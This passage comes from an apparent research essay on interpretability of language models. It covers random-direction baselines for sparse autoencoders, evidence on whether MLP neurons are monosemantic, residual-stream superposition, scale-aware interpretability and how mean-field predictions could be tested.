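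Mixed latents could also explain why steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior, often works poorly. But steering has other problems. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending on the vector's length. If directions stood for features and length for intensity, lengthening the vector should only strengthen the same effect. Hewitt optimized the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show how steering vectors usually behave.

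### What random directions can already do

An SAE can score well without having found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values, and a "soft-frozen" version whose decoder directions could move only slightly. On activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the frozen versions remained competitive with fully trained SAEs on the standard evaluations. For TopK SAEs, full training had clearly improved recovery of known features from synthetic data, but this advantage disappeared on the real activations.

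Ordinary training may not move the directions far either. In another SAE, the reconstruction error had leveled off after 10% of training, but most decoder directions still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with their random initial directions.

Noise calculations make both results less surprising. With 32,768 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, we can approximate a random activation vector by adding up the 160 directions that have the largest dot products with it, each weighted by its dot product, and rescaling the total as well as possible. This explains about 37% of the vector's squared length. An SAE should do much better, because real activations are far from random and it can train whatever is not frozen. But the random direction closest to any particular feature has a cosine of only about 0.08 with it, so a latent that barely moves from its starting point almost never points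 along a feature the model uses. An evaluation that gives a high score to an SAE made of such latents does not test whether latents match features.

A random baseline thus gives a zero point. If a trained SAE detects a concept with 85% accuracy and a frozen one with 83%, only the difference is evidence that training found something. The baseline doesn't show that the trained SAE's latents are meaningless, and it applies only to the evaluation used to test both. Other measures, such as the average absolute cosine, also need a zero point. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, that average is 0.017, so a similar value in Gemma would not by itself indicate mixed latents.

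### Are individual neurons cleaner than expected?

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition would explain. Several studies from 2026 question this. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations count as separate units. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

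Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image model that supplied some of the best-known examples of neurons with mixed meanings. With an improved architecture and the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. A network too small to represent every feature separately can therefore merge related features into a coarser one. The mean-field theories of superposition leave out this option because they assume that features are independent, so the network can only drop features or let them overlap.

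In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

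*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a Qwen model have a single role or one dominant role, though some have several unrelated roles. The model sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, known as experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and uses neurons directly to trace circuits.

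A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. More contributors can favor a mean-field approximation, but they also make circuits built from neurons harder to read.

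Even if MLP neurons had no superposition, there would still be crosstalk in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, and they all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is about 459,000 output directions, or 112 for each dimension. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that we should expect superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is far more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. If Linsefors is right, the noise calculations apply to probes on the residual stream and to virtual weights that pass through it, but not to the neurons. Replacing SAE latents with neurons would then avoid merged latents but not interference weights.

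Clean neurons are also not always the better tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### Averaging in stages

Mean-field theory averages over all the other features in one step, which loses the correlations between related ones. Renormalization, another method from physics, averages in stages. Each stage merges the finest details into coarser units and recalculates how strongly these units interact. With each stage, some details matter less and can eventually be safely ignored, while others matter more. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building interpretability tools on this idea.

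In an SAE, the scale might be the number of latents. A small SAE may have one latent for "scientist", while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A scale-aware tool should stop at the finest level the network has learned. It should also provide a guarantee, or at least a diagnostic, that the details below that level do not affect the behavior of interest. Such a diagnostic would address the main weakness of the noise account, its untested assumption that the discarded details are harmless. A scale-aware tool might also suit groups of features without clear boundaries, such as "Christmas" and the months.

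So far this is a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues survey existing work that resembles renormalization, but don't claim that neural networks are strictly renormalizable. Physicists know which scale to use, such as distance or energy, but nobody has established the right one for a language model. Until someone does, the approach can't guarantee anything about a trained network.

### Has anyone predicted a failure in advance?

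No published study seems to have measured mean-field quantities in a trained language model, used them to predict where an interpretability tool would fail, and then tested the prediction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso came closest. They used toy models to predict that SAEs with too low an L0 would have overlapping latents and work poorly, and they found both problems in SAEs trained on Gemma and Llama. But they based the prediction on correlations between features rather than mean-field quantities, and their diagnostic requires training the SAEs first.

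A related prediction about robustness turned out wrong in some cases. If crosstalk makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, then training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on image classifiers. They used an SAE to measure the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each latent, and calculated the effective number of features per neuron,

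$$\psi = \frac{1}{N}\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. Adversarial training lowered it for hard tasks or small networks. For easy tasks in networks with room to spare, it went up while the networks became more robust. The amount of superposition alone therefore does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

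Mean-field predictions are hard to test properly, partly because their inputs are hard to measure independently. For example, the estimate of how many features are active at once in Pythia-410M came from an SAE, and an SAE's L0 depends on how researchers set it up. Using such an estimate to predict when SAEs fail would be circular.

Using features that researchers know in advance would avoid this problem. For example, researchers could fine-tune models of several widths on text with a few thousand invented words, so that they know how many of these words are active at once. They could then predict the false-alarm rate of a probe for each word before training any probes. If the noise account is right, the rate should fall with width about as steeply as in the table for linear probes. The rates for words that tend to appear together should then deviate from the prediction, and the size of the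 deviation would show how much the correlations matter.
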